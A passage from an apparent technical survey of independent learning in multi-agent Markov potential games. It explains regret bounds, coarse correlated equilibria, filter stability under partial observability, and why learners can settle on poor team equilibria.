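After every step, each agent slightly adjusts its occupancy measure in the direction indicated by its latest reward. It also counts its own transitions to learn which occupancy measures are possible, and revises this estimate only when a count reaches a power of two. Unlike the agents in Yongacoglu and colleagues' algorithm, these agents need no common phases, clock or messages. They need only be given the same update rule, with suitable step sizes, beforehand. The theorem also assumes that each local state keeps mixing, so that an agent regularly visits all parts of its own state space.

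An agent's average *regret* is how much more it would have earned per step with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Etesami proves that this regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound depends on how long each agent takes to cover its own states. If ten agents have 50 local states each, there are 500 local states in total but about $10^{17}$ joint states.

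Low regret for every agent leads only to an approximate *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy. In the two-action game, always playing (1,1) is such a pattern, and so is playing (1,1) half the time and (2,2) the other half. Etesami's agents converge to an ordinary equilibrium if the game also satisfies a condition called variational stability, but this condition makes the equilibrium unique, which rules out the two-action game and every other team with several separate equilibria.

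In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) drop the assumption that agents see their own local state exactly. Each agent gets noisy observations of it and acts on a short window of its own observations and actions. They justify the short window by *filter stability*, a condition under which every new observation shrinks the difference between any two beliefs about the state by at least a fixed fraction $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, a window of 21 steps reduces the effect of the initial belief to under 1%.

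Filter stability must hold for every history, not just on average, and the hidden bit does not meet this condition. If two agents believe the bit is 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 and both observe a 1, their beliefs move to 0.31 and 0.5, which are further apart. For the condition to hold, local states have to change at random often enough to make old information useless.

Jordan and Kamgarpour's agents learn in episodes without communicating. If they visit the relevant windows often enough, they reach an approximate equilibrium with a quasi-polynomial number of samples, which does not grow exponentially with the number of agents. The theorem covers potential games and therefore all teams with separate local states. In simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative navigation task, longer windows brought the agents closer to a true equilibrium.

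The equilibrium may still be poor for the team. As in the randomised two-action game, agents that start near the equivalent of (1,1) can stay there, because neither algorithm compares its result with any better result the team has already achieved.
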